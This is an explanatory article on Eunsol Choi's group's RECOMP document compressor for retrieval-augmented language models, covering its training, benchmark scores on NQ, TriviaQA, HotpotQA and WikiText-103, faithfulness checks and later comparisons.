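# Eunsol Choi's RECOMP and research on retrieval-augmented language models

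## Retrieval augmentation and the questions Choi's group asked

Retrieval augmentation means finding documents relevant to a question and adding them to a language model's input before the model answers. During training, a language model stores what it learns from text in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This parametric knowledge has gaps and errors, and it stops growing when training ends. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call retrieval augmentation the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it lacks, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Further training is often not an option because it requires access to the parameters and can damage the model's existing abilities.

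Xu, Shi and Choi (2024), in *RECOMP*, illustrate the procedure with the question "when did they stop making the Nissan Xterra?" A retriever, a program that ranks passages by how well they match a question, picks five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, called the evidence documents. The system puts them in front of the question and passes everything to the answering model, the language model that writes the answer. Without the passages, the model incorrectly answers 2010. With them, it correctly answers 2015, but it has to read 749 extra tokens (words or parts of words). RECOMP (for "retrieve, compress, prepend") adds a small model, the compressor, that first summarizes the passages. In the example, the summary takes up 58 tokens and the answer is still 2015.

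Eunsol Choi, whose group produced RECOMP, is an assistant professor of computer science and data science at New York University, where she moved in 2024 from the University of Texas at Austin. According to NYU Courant's *Eunsol Choi Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2025), she works on systems that must cope with ambiguous questions and with sources that are imperfect or out of date. She wrote RECOMP with Fangyuan Xu, also at Texas, and Weijia Shi of the University of Washington. In a second paper, *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023), Hung-Ting Chen, Xu, Shane Arora and Choi measured how much of each paragraph-long answer the supplied documents support.

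Both papers first appeared in October 2023 and used models that are now outdated. In these experiments, the researchers fixed in advance how documents reach the answering model. By 2026, the model often runs as an agent and, as Tang and colleagues describe, chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, often over many rounds. Choi's research has also moved toward such agents. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), including Choi, built SAGE, a system that generates practice questions for search agents.

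### Why long evidence is a problem

Xu and colleagues start from three drawbacks of giving a model whole documents. The most obvious is the extra memory and computation required. The models in both papers are built on the transformer, a design whose memory and computation needs grow with the square of the input's length, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Lost in the Middle*. In the Xterra example, the evidence is dozens of times longer than the question.

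A model can also miss information that its input contains. Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions from Google searches and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 passages, exactly one of which held the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when the passage was at the beginning or the end, and lower when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo got 56.1% of the questions right with no documents and 88.3% when it received only the passage with the answer. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one badly placed, it did worse than with no documents. Retrieving 50 passages instead of 20 raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

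The exact shape of this curve has not held across later models. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the relevant text was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the beginning.

The remaining drawback is that irrelevant text can distract the model. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems. Accuracy dropped sharply, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant information recovered only some of it. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested retrieval itself in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using 14,000 questions about people and things that ranged from obscure to famous. They gave models a single retrieved passage for each question. For one version of GPT-3,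 the passage turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%, a net gain of 7 points. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. It could hurt with popular ones, where the model's parametric knowledge was often enough and the passage could mislead. Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved only when the subject's Wikipedia page drew few readers, which raised accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. RECOMP pursues the same idea by letting the compressor return an empty summary, which Choi's group calls selective augmentation.

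However, "irrelevant" covers several kinds of text. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that unrelated text lowered the score of the correct answer only slightly in all but one of the models tested, and that related text without the answer could help. When asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", one model favored words like "love" and "football", but it favored languages when the prompt was preceded by a sentence about Russian in Russia. A compressor that deletes everything except the answer might therefore delete some useful hints.

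### The 2022 study of conflicting sources

The documents a model reads can conflict with its parametric knowledge. A common cause is new information that contradicts what the model learned earlier, according to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025). In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) asked which source determines the answer. They worked mainly with Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system that reads up to 100 passages at once.

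The model mostly copied its answers from the passages. Only 3.4% of its answers on one question set, and 6.2% on another, did not appear in them. Chen, Zhang and Choi then replaced the correct answer in every passage with a random name or date of the same type. If the model still gave the original answer, it must have drawn on parametric knowledge. Among cases in which the model gave either the original answer or the substitute, a system that trained on and read a single passage gave the original 14.1% of the time, compared with 3.6% for one that used 100 passages. Their explanation is that the correct answer appears somewhere among 100 passages nearly nine times in ten, so a model trained this way learns to rely on them.

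The model behaved differently when the passages contradicted each other. Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages that contained the answer, and the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On the second question set the gap was wider, 59% to 15%. They concluded that the model uses its parametric knowledge to choose between conflicting answers. The margin probably overstates the effect, because they used only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, and its preference for the original answer weakened when they replaced the random substitutes with more realistic ones.

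When the researchers negated every sentence containing the answer, so that a passage read "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East", the model still returned the original answer (here, 1995) in 71% of cases. It chose a plausible answer regardless of what the sentence meant. The model's confidence did not reveal the conflict either. Its confidence in the correct answer fell in about half of the examples from the first question set, and that proportion was nearly the same whether a quarter or all of the relevant passages contained a substitute answer. A separate model trained to detect conflicts and withhold an answer judged 98.6% of cases correctly on the kind of conflict it had trained on, but 13.6% on conflicts that arose from ambiguous questions.

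Chen and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Most of their conflicts were artificial, and they expected models with richer parametric knowledge to copy less. They also studied only short answers, leaving answers of several sentences to later work. The long-answer study, with the same first author, examined those longer answers.

### Correct, faithful and attributed

It is hard to tell where a short answer came from, even when it matches the reference. A compressor makes this harder, because it can drop the relevant sentence or add something that no document contains. Correctness, faithfulness and attribution are separate properties. An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts. A summary is faithful if it contains only what the source documents support. An answer is attributed if the evidence documents support every sentence in it.

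The standard definition of attribution comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would agree with "According to *P*, *s*". The statement need not use the source's wording. In their example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month he released his first solo album. The statement that he was 25 at the time is attributable to the passage because a reader can get his age by subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not require the source to be correct.

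Any of the three properties can be present without the others. In an invented example, a lighthouse received electric light in 1924, but the only document the retriever finds has a misprint: "Built in 1871, the lighthouse received electric light in 1942." Someone asks when the lighthouse received electric light.

| Summary | Answer | Answer correct? | Summary faithful? | Answer attributed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
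| "It received electric light in 1924." | 1924 | yes | no | no |
| "It received electric light in 1942." | 1871 | no | yes | no |
| "The tallest on its coast, it received electric light in 1942." | 1942 | no | no | yes |

In the top row, the compressor has corrected the misprint from its own parametric knowledge, so the result is true but the document does not support it. In the bottom row, the answer repeats the document's error, and the remark about height has no source.

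When a system includes a compressor, the documents must support the summary, and the summary must support the answer. If both hold, the documents support the answer too. Either can fail. The answer 1924 follows from a summary that the documents don't support, so a reader who checked it only against the summary would miss the error. With 1871, the documents support the summary, but the answering model departed from it. The invented height doesn't affect this question, though it would matter if someone asked for the tallest lighthouse on the coast.

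Xu and colleagues require a good summary to be short, useful and faithful, but they trained their compressors only for the first two qualities and checked faithfulness by hand afterwards. The long-answer study involves no compressor, so its annotators compared answers directly with documents.

Researchers use the word "faithful" loosely. Chen and colleagues sometimes call an answer "faithful" when they mean attributed, and so does *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), whose annotators judged sentences for support and truth separately. They allowed for all four combinations, and an outdated source is one reason a supported sentence may be false. Other researchers use the word more strictly. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a citation is faithful only if the cited text helped cause the answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) also distinguishes a source that supports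 an answer from one that the model used. Neither attribution nor RECOMP's kind of faithfulness establishes that a source helped cause the answer, because a document may support a sentence that the model would have written anyway.

### Test sets and measures

Choi's group drew on five existing collections.

- Natural Questions (NQ) consists of real, anonymised Google queries, for which, as Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) describe in *Natural Questions*, annotators marked answers in Wikipedia pages.
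- TriviaQA, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), has 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts; Choi worked on it as a doctoral student at the University of Washington.
- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one document.
- WikiText-103, which Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, contains no questions; a model has to predict running text from Wikipedia.
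- ELI5, by Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), gathers 270,000 threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people answer open questions in a paragraph or so.

The 2022 study used the first two, RECOMP the first four, and the long-answer study ELI5.

The usual score for short answers is exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, so "the 2015 model year" is marked wrong if the reference is "2015". Liu and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues instead accepted any output that contained a reference answer, so their percentages are not comparable with EM scores. Both measures score only the answer, so a correct answer from parametric knowledge counts the same as one drawn from the retrieved documents. Tang and colleagues add that a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell whether the retriever missed the evidence or the model failed to use it.

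WikiText-103 calls for perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model. For a text of *N* tokens, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token in light of the tokens before it, averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and exponentiates:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens) )

A model that gave each actual next token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Retrieved text that makes the next words easier to predict lowers perplexity, even if nothing in it is true.

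## How RECOMP compresses documents, and its benchmark results

RECOMP trains only the compressor between the retriever and the answering model, leaving those two unchanged. Xu and colleagues treat the answering model as a black box, giving it text and observing only its answers or the probabilities it assigns. Their extractive compressor copies whole sentences from the evidence documents, while their abstractive compressor writes a new summary. To create training data for both, the researchers put a candidate text in front of a question and check how well the answering model does with it.

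### The extractive compressor

The extractive compressor is an encoder with 110 million parameters, about half a percent of the size of the model that answers the questions. It turns the question and each sentence into separate lists of numbers, called embeddings. To measure a sentence's similarity to the question, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. It then passes on the most similar sentence, or the top two for the multi-document questions of HotpotQA. Because it always selects a fixed number of sentences for each dataset, it cannot return an empty summary.

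Xu and colleagues started from Contriever, an existing retriever whose embeddings already match questions with text on the same topic. A sentence can be on topic and still be useless, so they trained the encoder further:

1. Split the five retrieved documents into sentences, put the title of the Wikipedia page in front of each, and keep the top 20.
2. Give the answering model the question with one of these sentences at a time, and score the result. For questions the score is exact match, so a sentence either leads to the right answer or doesn't. For WikiText-103 it is the log probability of the text that actually comes next.
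3. Take the sentence with the best score as the positive example.
4. Among the sentences that scored worse, take up to five that the encoder rates most similar to the question. These are the negatives.
5. Adjust the encoder so that the question's embedding moves toward the positive and away from the negatives.

Step 4 picks out misleading sentences. For the question "who got the first nobel prize in physics", the retrieved documents include a statement that Ernest Lawrence won the physics prize in 1939, which shares most of the question's words but doesn't answer it. If all the sentences for a question score alike, there are no negatives, so the researchers dropped such questions. In all, filtering removed 46% of the NQ examples and 69% of the HotpotQA examples. The procedure suits HotpotQA less well because it tests one sentence at a time, so a sentence that helps only in combination with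 another can end up among the negatives.

The adjustment in step 5 minimizes a contrastive loss. For a question *x*, a positive *p* and negatives *n*, with sim for similarity, it is

loss = −log( e^sim(*x*, *p*) / ( e^sim(*x*, *p*) + Σ e^sim(*x*, *n*) ) )

Suppose the positive has a similarity of 2 and two negatives have similarities of 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the fraction is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67 and the loss is about 0.41. If training raises the positive's similarity to 4, the loss drops to 0.07. If the encoder had instead given the positive a similarity of 1 and the stronger negative 2, the loss would have been 1.41.

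The formula comes from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which introduced a retriever called DPR. DPR's positive example was a passage relevant to the question. RECOMP instead uses the sentence that the answering model performed best with, whether or not a person would call it relevant.

### The abstractive compressor

The abstractive compressor has 775 million parameters and started as T5-large, an older model that had already learned to summarize. Xu and colleagues trained it by distillation, teaching it to imitate the output of a larger model, GPT-3.5.

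For each training question, GPT-3.5 read the five documents and wrote a summary. On NQ and TriviaQA the prompt asked for two sentences that could be used to answer the question. On HotpotQA it asked for a chain of reasoning toward the answer, which shifts part of the answering model's work to the compressor. The answering model then tried the question twice, with the summary and with no evidence at all, and the two results determined what T5 should learn to write:

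| Answer with the summary | Answer with no evidence | What T5 learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | the summary |
| right | right | the summary |
| wrong | right | nothing |
| wrong | wrong | (example discarded) |

Selective augmentation comes from the third row, which produced 25% of the training targets for NQ, 16% for TriviaQA and 4% for HotpotQA. In the second row, the target is still a summary even though the answering model already knows the answer. T5 therefore learns to return nothing only when a summary would do harm, not when it is merely unnecessary. It learns even this only partly, since the trained compressor often returns nothing when it should write a summary, or writes one when it should return nothing.

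Neither procedure checks the output against the documents. The trials select useful outputs, and the two-sentence prompt, the fixed number of sentences and the empty targets keep them short. The missing check matters less for the extractive compressor, because it can only copy. With the abstractive compressor, GPT-3.5 may add the right answer from its own parametric knowledge, and the summary passes when the answering model repeats it. The lighthouse summary that corrected 1942 to 1924 without saying so would have become a training target. Xu and colleagues relied on GPT-3.5 being a good summarizer.

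### Question-answering scores

In the main experiments, Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, answered the questions. A version of Contriever retrieved the five passages for each question from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The prompt also included five sample questions with answers, which the token counts leave out. Xu and colleagues trained a separate pair of compressors for each collection. The table shows exact match scores and, for NQ, the average length of the evidence.

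| Evidence given to Flan-UL2 | Tokens (NQ) | NQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0 | 49.3 | 17.8 |
| Best-ranked document | 132 | 33.1 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| Five documents | 660 | 39.4 | 62.4 | 32.8 |
| *Extractive* | | | | |
| Random sentence | 32 | 23.3 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Contriever, without RECOMP's training | 36 | 30.1 | 53.7 | 28.6 |
| DPR | 39 | 34.3 | 56.6 | 27.4 |
| RECOMP | 37 | 36.6 | 59.0 | 30.4 |
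| Oracle | 34 | 60.2 | 79.3 | 41.8 |
| *Abstractive* | | | | |
| T5, without RECOMP's training | 10 | 25.9 | 55.2 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 37.1 | 62.0 | 31.6 |
| RECOMP | 36 | 37.0 | 58.7 | 28.2 |
| Oracle | 51 | 45.7 | 71.0 | 35.8 |

On NQ, the abstractive compressor cut the evidence from 660 tokens to 36 and lowered the score by 2.4 points. It is fairer to judge that loss against how much the documents helped. Five documents raised the model's score by 17.4 points over answering unaided, and the summaries kept 15 of those points, or 86%. On TriviaQA, where the documents helped less, the summaries kept 72% of the gain. The extractive compressor did about as well there, scoring slightly higher on exact match and slightly lower on F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers. Xu and colleagues call the abstractive approach more effective on TriviaQA, but that is true only on F1.

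RECOMP's training raised the score of Contriever's chosen sentence on NQ from 30.1 to 36.6, but added only 1.8 points on HotpotQA. On NQ, the trained encoder also beat DPR, which had been trained on that dataset. Its single sentence scored higher than the entire top-ranked document, at less than a third of the length, which is possible because the sentence can come from any of the five documents.

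Abstractive compression also lost the most on HotpotQA, 4.6 points. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because even very large models have difficulty combining several documents. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5's summaries scored 31.6, above both trained compressors. Most of the loss came from training T5 to imitate those summaries. The HotpotQA scores are based on a sample of 500 questions, so the extractive compressor's deficit of 2.4 points amounts to 12 answers.

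Average scores combine gains and losses. When the researchers replaced the five documents with GPT-3.5's summaries on NQ, 10% of the questions went from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. In one example, a shorter text corrected the answer to the NQ question "host of the late show who was once a correspondent for the daily ...". The reference answer is Stephen Colbert. Flan-UL2 answered Chelsea Handler with no documents and Samantha Bee with five. Two of the five passages were about an Irish talk show. The most relevant passage said that Colbert took over the "Late Show" in 2015, but then listed other people who had left "The Daily Show", ending with Bee, "former correspondent", and her new late-night program. The first sentence of RECOMP's abstractive summary said that Colbert had been a correspondent and became the host, and the summary left Bee out. Flan-UL2 then gave the right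 answer. Xu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the benefit of compression, but full documents still scored higher than either trained compressor on all three collections.

#### What the oracles measure

An oracle chooses text knowing the correct answer, so no real system could use its method. The extractive oracle tries every sentence in the documents and keeps the one that works best. With that sentence, Flan-UL2 scored 60.2 on NQ, compared with 39.4 with all five documents. The abstractive oracle can only choose between GPT-3.5's summary and no text, and it scored 45.7. Xu and colleagues conclude that removing irrelevant text would help the model considerably.

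The oracle's score of 60.2 probably overstates how much a better compressor could gain. Only 34% of the oracle's sentences contain the reference answer, so on at least 26% of the questions Flan-UL2 answered correctly from a sentence without it. Some of those sentences may have been useful hints. Others may have led to the right answer by luck, since the oracle has many attempts at each question and keeps any that succeeds. A compressor that doesn't know the answer can't identify those sentences.

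### Predicting Wikipedia text

For WikiText-103 articles, Xu and colleagues trained the compressors with the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (117 million parameters). They searched Wikipedia with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and fetched new documents every 32 tokens.

| Evidence given to GPT-2 | Tokens | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.84 |
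| Best-ranked document | 141 | 32.90 |
| Five documents | 512 | 35.53 |
| GPT-3.5 summary | 33 | 34.84 |
| RECOMP, extractive | 31 | 33.67 |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 15 | 33.64 |
| Extractive oracle | 32 | 30.36 |

Here one document did better than five, the opposite of the pattern on questions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant documents, but GPT-2's limited input size may be another reason. The experiment follows the design of *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023), which limited the input to 1,024 tokens and cut the beginning of the article when the documents and article together exceeded that limit. One document of 141 tokens leaves room for 883 tokens of the article, while 512 tokens of documents leave room for only 512. If RECOMP's experiment used the same rule, the extra documents replaced text from the article itself, which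 is often the best guide to how the article continues. Ram and colleagues used only one document at a time.

How strong the compression looks also depends on the baseline. The extracted sentence is 6% as long as the five documents but 22% as long as the single document, which is more helpful than the five despite being shorter.

With summaries averaging 15 tokens, about a tenth of the single document's length, the abstractive compressor came within 0.74 of the document's perplexity. That average is low partly because it includes empty summaries. The compressor wrote something in only 33% of cases, and those summaries averaged around 45 tokens.

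Xu and colleagues generated the training data by giving GPT-3.5 four prompts and keeping whichever output gave the lowest perplexity. In two prompts, they told it to use the documents to generate the next sentence or two of the article. In another, they asked it to pick sentences likely to come next, and in only one did they ask for a plain summary. The compressor therefore learned partly to draft a continuation. A good draft contains many of the words that follow, so it lowers perplexity whether or not the documents support it. The perplexity scores are evidence that short text can help prediction, but weaker evidence that the compressor condenses what it reads.

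The uncompressed baseline could also have been stronger. Ram and colleagues found that retrieving documents more often works better. By replacing the document every four tokens, they lowered the smallest GPT-2's perplexity from 37.5 to 29.6, which is below that of RECOMP's oracle, although retrieving this often takes a lot of computation.

### Speed

Token counts don't translate directly into time, so Xu and colleagues also timed Flan-UL2 on the NQ questions.

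| Evidence | Answering (seconds) | Compressing (seconds) | Questions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,104 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Five documents | 10,584 | 0 | 0.34 |
| RECOMP, extractive | 4,880 | 113 | 0.72 |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 4,936 | 871 | 0.62 |

Shortening the evidence by a factor of 18 made the system only about twice as fast. Compression can't reduce most of the remaining time, because Flan-UL2 needs 4,104 seconds to read the sample questions and write its answers even with no documents. Five documents add 6,480 seconds, of which extractive compression saved 86% and abstractive compression 74%. The abstractive compressor is slower because it writes its summary token by token, while the extractive one only compares embeddings. Xu and colleagues expect compression to save more time with larger answering models, which take longer to process each token of evidence.

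### Other retrievers and other answering models

A compressor is more practical if it still works with a different retriever or answering model. Xu and colleagues tested new retrievers on NQ without retraining the compressors. When DPR supplied the documents, Flan-UL2 scored 42.4 with all five, 37.4 with abstractive summaries and 35.8 with extracted sentences. The summaries beat DPR's best-ranked document (36.6), and the extracted sentences fell just short of it. The summaries scored 5 points lower than the five documents, about twice the loss with the retriever used in training. With the original Contriever, a weaker retriever in this test, the loss stayed near 2.5 points.

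On WikiText-103, the GPT-2 compressors also helped larger models. Xu and colleagues gave the text these compressors selected or wrote to GPT2-XL and to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. GPT-J's perplexity fell from 11.44 without evidence to 10.66 with abstractive summaries, compared with 10.57 with a full document. The summaries therefore provided 90% of the full document's improvement, a slightly larger share than with GPT-2.

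On questions the results were much worse. The researchers took the compressors trained with Flan-UL2 and gave their output to LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta:

| Evidence given to LLaMA-13B | NQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 65.0 | 24.2 |
| Five documents | 37.0 | 70.6 | 37.0 |
| Contriever, without RECOMP's training | 32.5 | 65.9 | 34.6 |
| RECOMP, extractive | 34.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 |
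| RECOMP, abstractive | 36.3 | 66.3 | 30.8 |

On TriviaQA, the extracted sentence added 0.3 points, while five documents added 5.6. Sentences chosen by the untrained Contriever did better on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA, so the training that had helped Flan-UL2 slightly hurt LLaMA there. Only the abstractive summaries on NQ did well, losing 0.7 points.

Xu and colleagues describe these results as robust in the main text but "rather negative" in the appendix. They base the claim of robustness on LLaMA losing less than 5 points with the abstractive summaries on NQ and TriviaQA. That standard is lenient for TriviaQA, where LLaMA loses only 5.6 points with no documents at all. In the abstract, they claim transfer to other models only for language modeling, which is the claim their data support.

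They suspect that the difficulty lies in parametric knowledge. Whether a sentence helps depends on what the model already knows, and the trials measured this only for Flan-UL2. The oracle results are consistent with that explanation. LLaMA scored 56.6 on NQ with sentences chosen using its own answers, but only 40.9 with sentences chosen the same way for Flan-UL2. The benefit of compression also depends on the answering model among newer models. When Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, gave identical RECOMP text to 20 models on HotpotQA, the weakest scored 23.8 points higher than with full documents and the strongest scored 0.2 lower.

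## What inspection of the compressed text shows

### Faithfulness of the summaries

An answer can match the reference even if the summary behind it has no basis in the documents, so Xu and colleagues also read some of the summaries. For each question-answering dataset, they randomly sampled 30 non-empty summaries from GPT-3.5 and 30 from the trained T5 compressor. They judged whether the documents supported each summary and whether it was comprehensive, meaning it contained enough information to answer the question, wherever that information came from.

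| Collection | Summaries by | Fully faithful | Partly faithful | Not faithful | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | GPT-3.5 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| NQ | RECOMP | 80% | 13% | 7% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 | 97% | 0% | 3% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | RECOMP | 83% | 3% | 14% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 74% | 0% | 26% | 78% |
| HotpotQA | RECOMP | 67% | 0% | 33% | 74% |

In the abstract, Xu and colleagues call the summaries "largely faithful". That description fits NQ and TriviaQA better than HotpotQA, where a third of the summaries were unfaithful and only 40% were both faithful and comprehensive.

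Thirty summaries per collection are too few to measure faithfulness precisely. On NQ, 24 of RECOMP's 30 summaries were faithful, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%. GPT-3.5 had 27 faithful summaries out of 30, and its interval of about 74% to 97% overlaps widely with RECOMP's. Pooling the three collections gives about 69 of 90 for RECOMP and 78 of 90 for GPT-3.5, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The annotators had also designed the compressor.

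Some of the labels are debatable. One NQ question asks when episode 12 of season 2 of "Miraculous Ladybug" will come out. A retrieved passage says that the season would reach Netflix in North America in December 2017, "with 13 episodes to be released". RECOMP's summary gives December 2017 as the date for episode 12. Xu and colleagues marked the summary unfaithful, though a more lenient reader might accept the inference.

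Other errors are obvious. A HotpotQA question asks which organization the composer of the ballet "The Seasons" directed from 1905 to 1928. The passages name the composer, Alexander Glazunov, but no post he held in those years. GPT-3.5 wrote a six-step chain of reasoning that gave the post to the choreographer, Marius Petipa, and then concluded that the composer had directed the Imperial Ballet. Xu and colleagues labeled this summary unfaithful but comprehensive, so a summary can be labeled comprehensive even if its answer is invented. An accurate summary can also omit the answer. Asked for the novel in which Flora Poste moves in with the Starkadders, RECOMP accurately described their rundown farm in Sussex but left out its name, Cold Comfort Farm, which is also in the novel's title.

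Unfaithful summaries explain only some of the changes in exact match. Xu and colleagues examined about 20 questions per dataset on which GPT-3.5's summary and the full documents led to different scores. On NQ, 61% of these differences came from ambiguous questions or from two answers with the same meaning, and 17% came from errors in the summary. On HotpotQA, half came from questions whose documents did not fully support the reference answer. In those cases, either GPT-3.5 made up the right answer in its summary, or the answering model gave it without adequate support when it read the full documents.

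### Copying wrong answers

Answering models tend to copy from the text they are given, which helps only if that text contains the correct answer. For NQ, Xu and colleagues counted how often the evidence contained the reference answer and, when it didn't, how often Flan-UL2 still copied its answer from the evidence. They credit their compressor with cutting such copying from 81% to 39%.

Those percentages are shares of different sets of questions, however. Compression also removes correct answers, which leaves more questions on which the model can only copy a wrong one. The last column below corrects for this by multiplying the copying rate by the share of questions whose evidence lacks the answer.

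| Evidence (NQ) | Contains the answer | Copying when it doesn't | Wrong copying, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five documents | 57% | 81% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 summary | 45% | 85% | 47% |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 34% | 39% | 26% |
| RECOMP, extractive | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| Contriever's sentence, without RECOMP's training | 25% | 36% | 27% |

Wrong copying still falls, but with abstractive compression it falls by about a quarter instead of a half. With extractive compression, most of the reduction seems to come from giving the model a single sentence, which contains few names and dates to copy. The sentence Contriever selected before RECOMP's training did almost as well.

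The abstractive figure has a different explanation. In a separate analysis, Xu and colleagues report that the compressor returned an empty summary for 36% of NQ questions, and a model can't copy from an empty summary. If the copying analysis counts these cases as evidence without the answer, they make up 36 of the 66 questions in every 100 whose evidence lacks it. All 26 instances of wrong copying must then come from the 30 with non-empty summaries, a rate of about 86%, practically the same as with GPT-3.5's summaries.

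This calculation from the published tables depends on that assumption. It is plausible because the copying analysis lists an exact match score of 37.0 for RECOMP, the same as for the full NQ test, which includes empty summaries. If it holds, the language model copies from the summaries RECOMP does write as often as from those of its teacher, and the whole improvement comes from the cases in which RECOMP writes nothing.

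### When the compressor returns nothing

Returning nothing is an intended feature, selective augmentation, and Xu and colleagues checked how well the compressor chooses when to do it. They compared it with the abstractive oracle, which drops GPT-3.5's summary only if the model would answer correctly without it and incorrectly with it. The results for NQ were:

| RECOMP gives | Oracle gives | Share of questions | Correct with RECOMP | Correct with oracle |
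|---|---|---|---|---|
| a summary | a summary | 60% | 47% | 49% |
| a summary | nothing | 4% | 31% | 100% |
| nothing | a summary | 32% | 11% | 25% |
| nothing | nothing | 4% | 100% | 100% |

F1 measures how closely the compressor matches the oracle in choosing when to return an empty summary. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the compressor's empty summaries that were right and the share of the oracle's empty summaries that the compressor matched. Of every 100 questions, the compressor returns an empty summary for 36 and the oracle for 8, and both do so for 4. The proportions are therefore 4/36 and 4/8, and F1 is 2 × 4 / (36 + 8) = 0.18. The published figure is 0.19, a difference probably due to rounding. F1 is 0.20 on TriviaQA and 0.10 on HotpotQA.

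Choosing at random scored 0.10, 0.08 and 0.00 on the three collections. But this baseline returns nothing as often as the oracle does, which on NQ is far less often than RECOMP does. A random compressor that returned nothing for 36% of the questions would score about 0.13, so RECOMP's advantage over chance is smaller than it looks.

But F1 exaggerates the harm. The oracle keeps the summary even when the model does equally well without it, so an empty one counts as a mistake. In the third row of the table, the model answers 11% of the questions correctly with no evidence and 25% with the oracle's summary. Without the summary, the model therefore loses a correct answer on only 14% of these questions, or four to five of the 32. On the other 27 or so, the summary doesn't change whether the model is right, so leaving it empty just saves tokens.

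On NQ, deciding when to provide a summary matters more than the summary's quality. The oracle beats RECOMP by 8.6 points there. About 4.5 of those points come from questions where RECOMP should have provided a summary but didn't, and 2.8 from questions where it should have withheld one. Only about 1.2 come from the oracle's better results when both provide a summary. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, weaker summaries account for roughly half of the gap.

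RECOMP returned an empty summary for 36% of NQ questions. Flan-UL2 answered about 21% of these correctly, close to the 22% it scored on all NQ questions without documents. It no longer copied wrong answers from the evidence, but most of its answers were still wrong.

### Right answers without visible support

The abstractive system's correct answers to questions with empty summaries can only have come from parametric knowledge. There are about 7.5 such answers per 100 NQ questions, a fifth of all the system's correct answers.

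A cruder method is to subtract the share of evidence containing the answer from exact match, which gives a lower limit on how often the model answers correctly when the answer is not in the text. The difference is 26 points for the extractive oracle's sentences, 9 for RECOMP's extracted sentences and 3 for its abstractive summaries. The true numbers are probably higher, because the model also misses some answers that are in the text. For the abstractive summaries, the empty ones alone account for 7.5 points.

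With extractive compression, at least 23% of the correct answers did not appear in the sentence the model read. The model most likely drew these answers from its parametric knowledge, perhaps prompted by a related name in the sentence. But the count relies on matching strings, and a sentence can support an answer without containing it, as in the George Harrison example. A sentence can also contain the answer string without supporting the answer, as when the right year is attached to a different event. Someone would have to read the sentences to tell these cases apart, and Xu and colleagues read only abstractive summaries.

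### Later tests with more documents

RECOMP has since become a standard baseline for newer compressors. In *EFFCOMP*, Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026) reran both RECOMP compressors to compare them with their own method, EffComp, which discards the less relevant documents and then copies selected sentences from the rest. They used 30 retrieved documents instead of five, and Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to answer the questions. CompAct, another competing method, uses a 7-billion-parameter model to revise a summary repeatedly as it reads. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contain the reference answer, with the compression ratio in brackets.

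| Evidence given to Gemma-2-9B | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty documents | 34.6 | 30.1 | 77.4 |
| RECOMP, extractive | 25.6 (29×) | 22.8 (30×) | 73.1 (32×) |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 27.9 (132×) | 27.6 (48×) | 73.0 (139×) |
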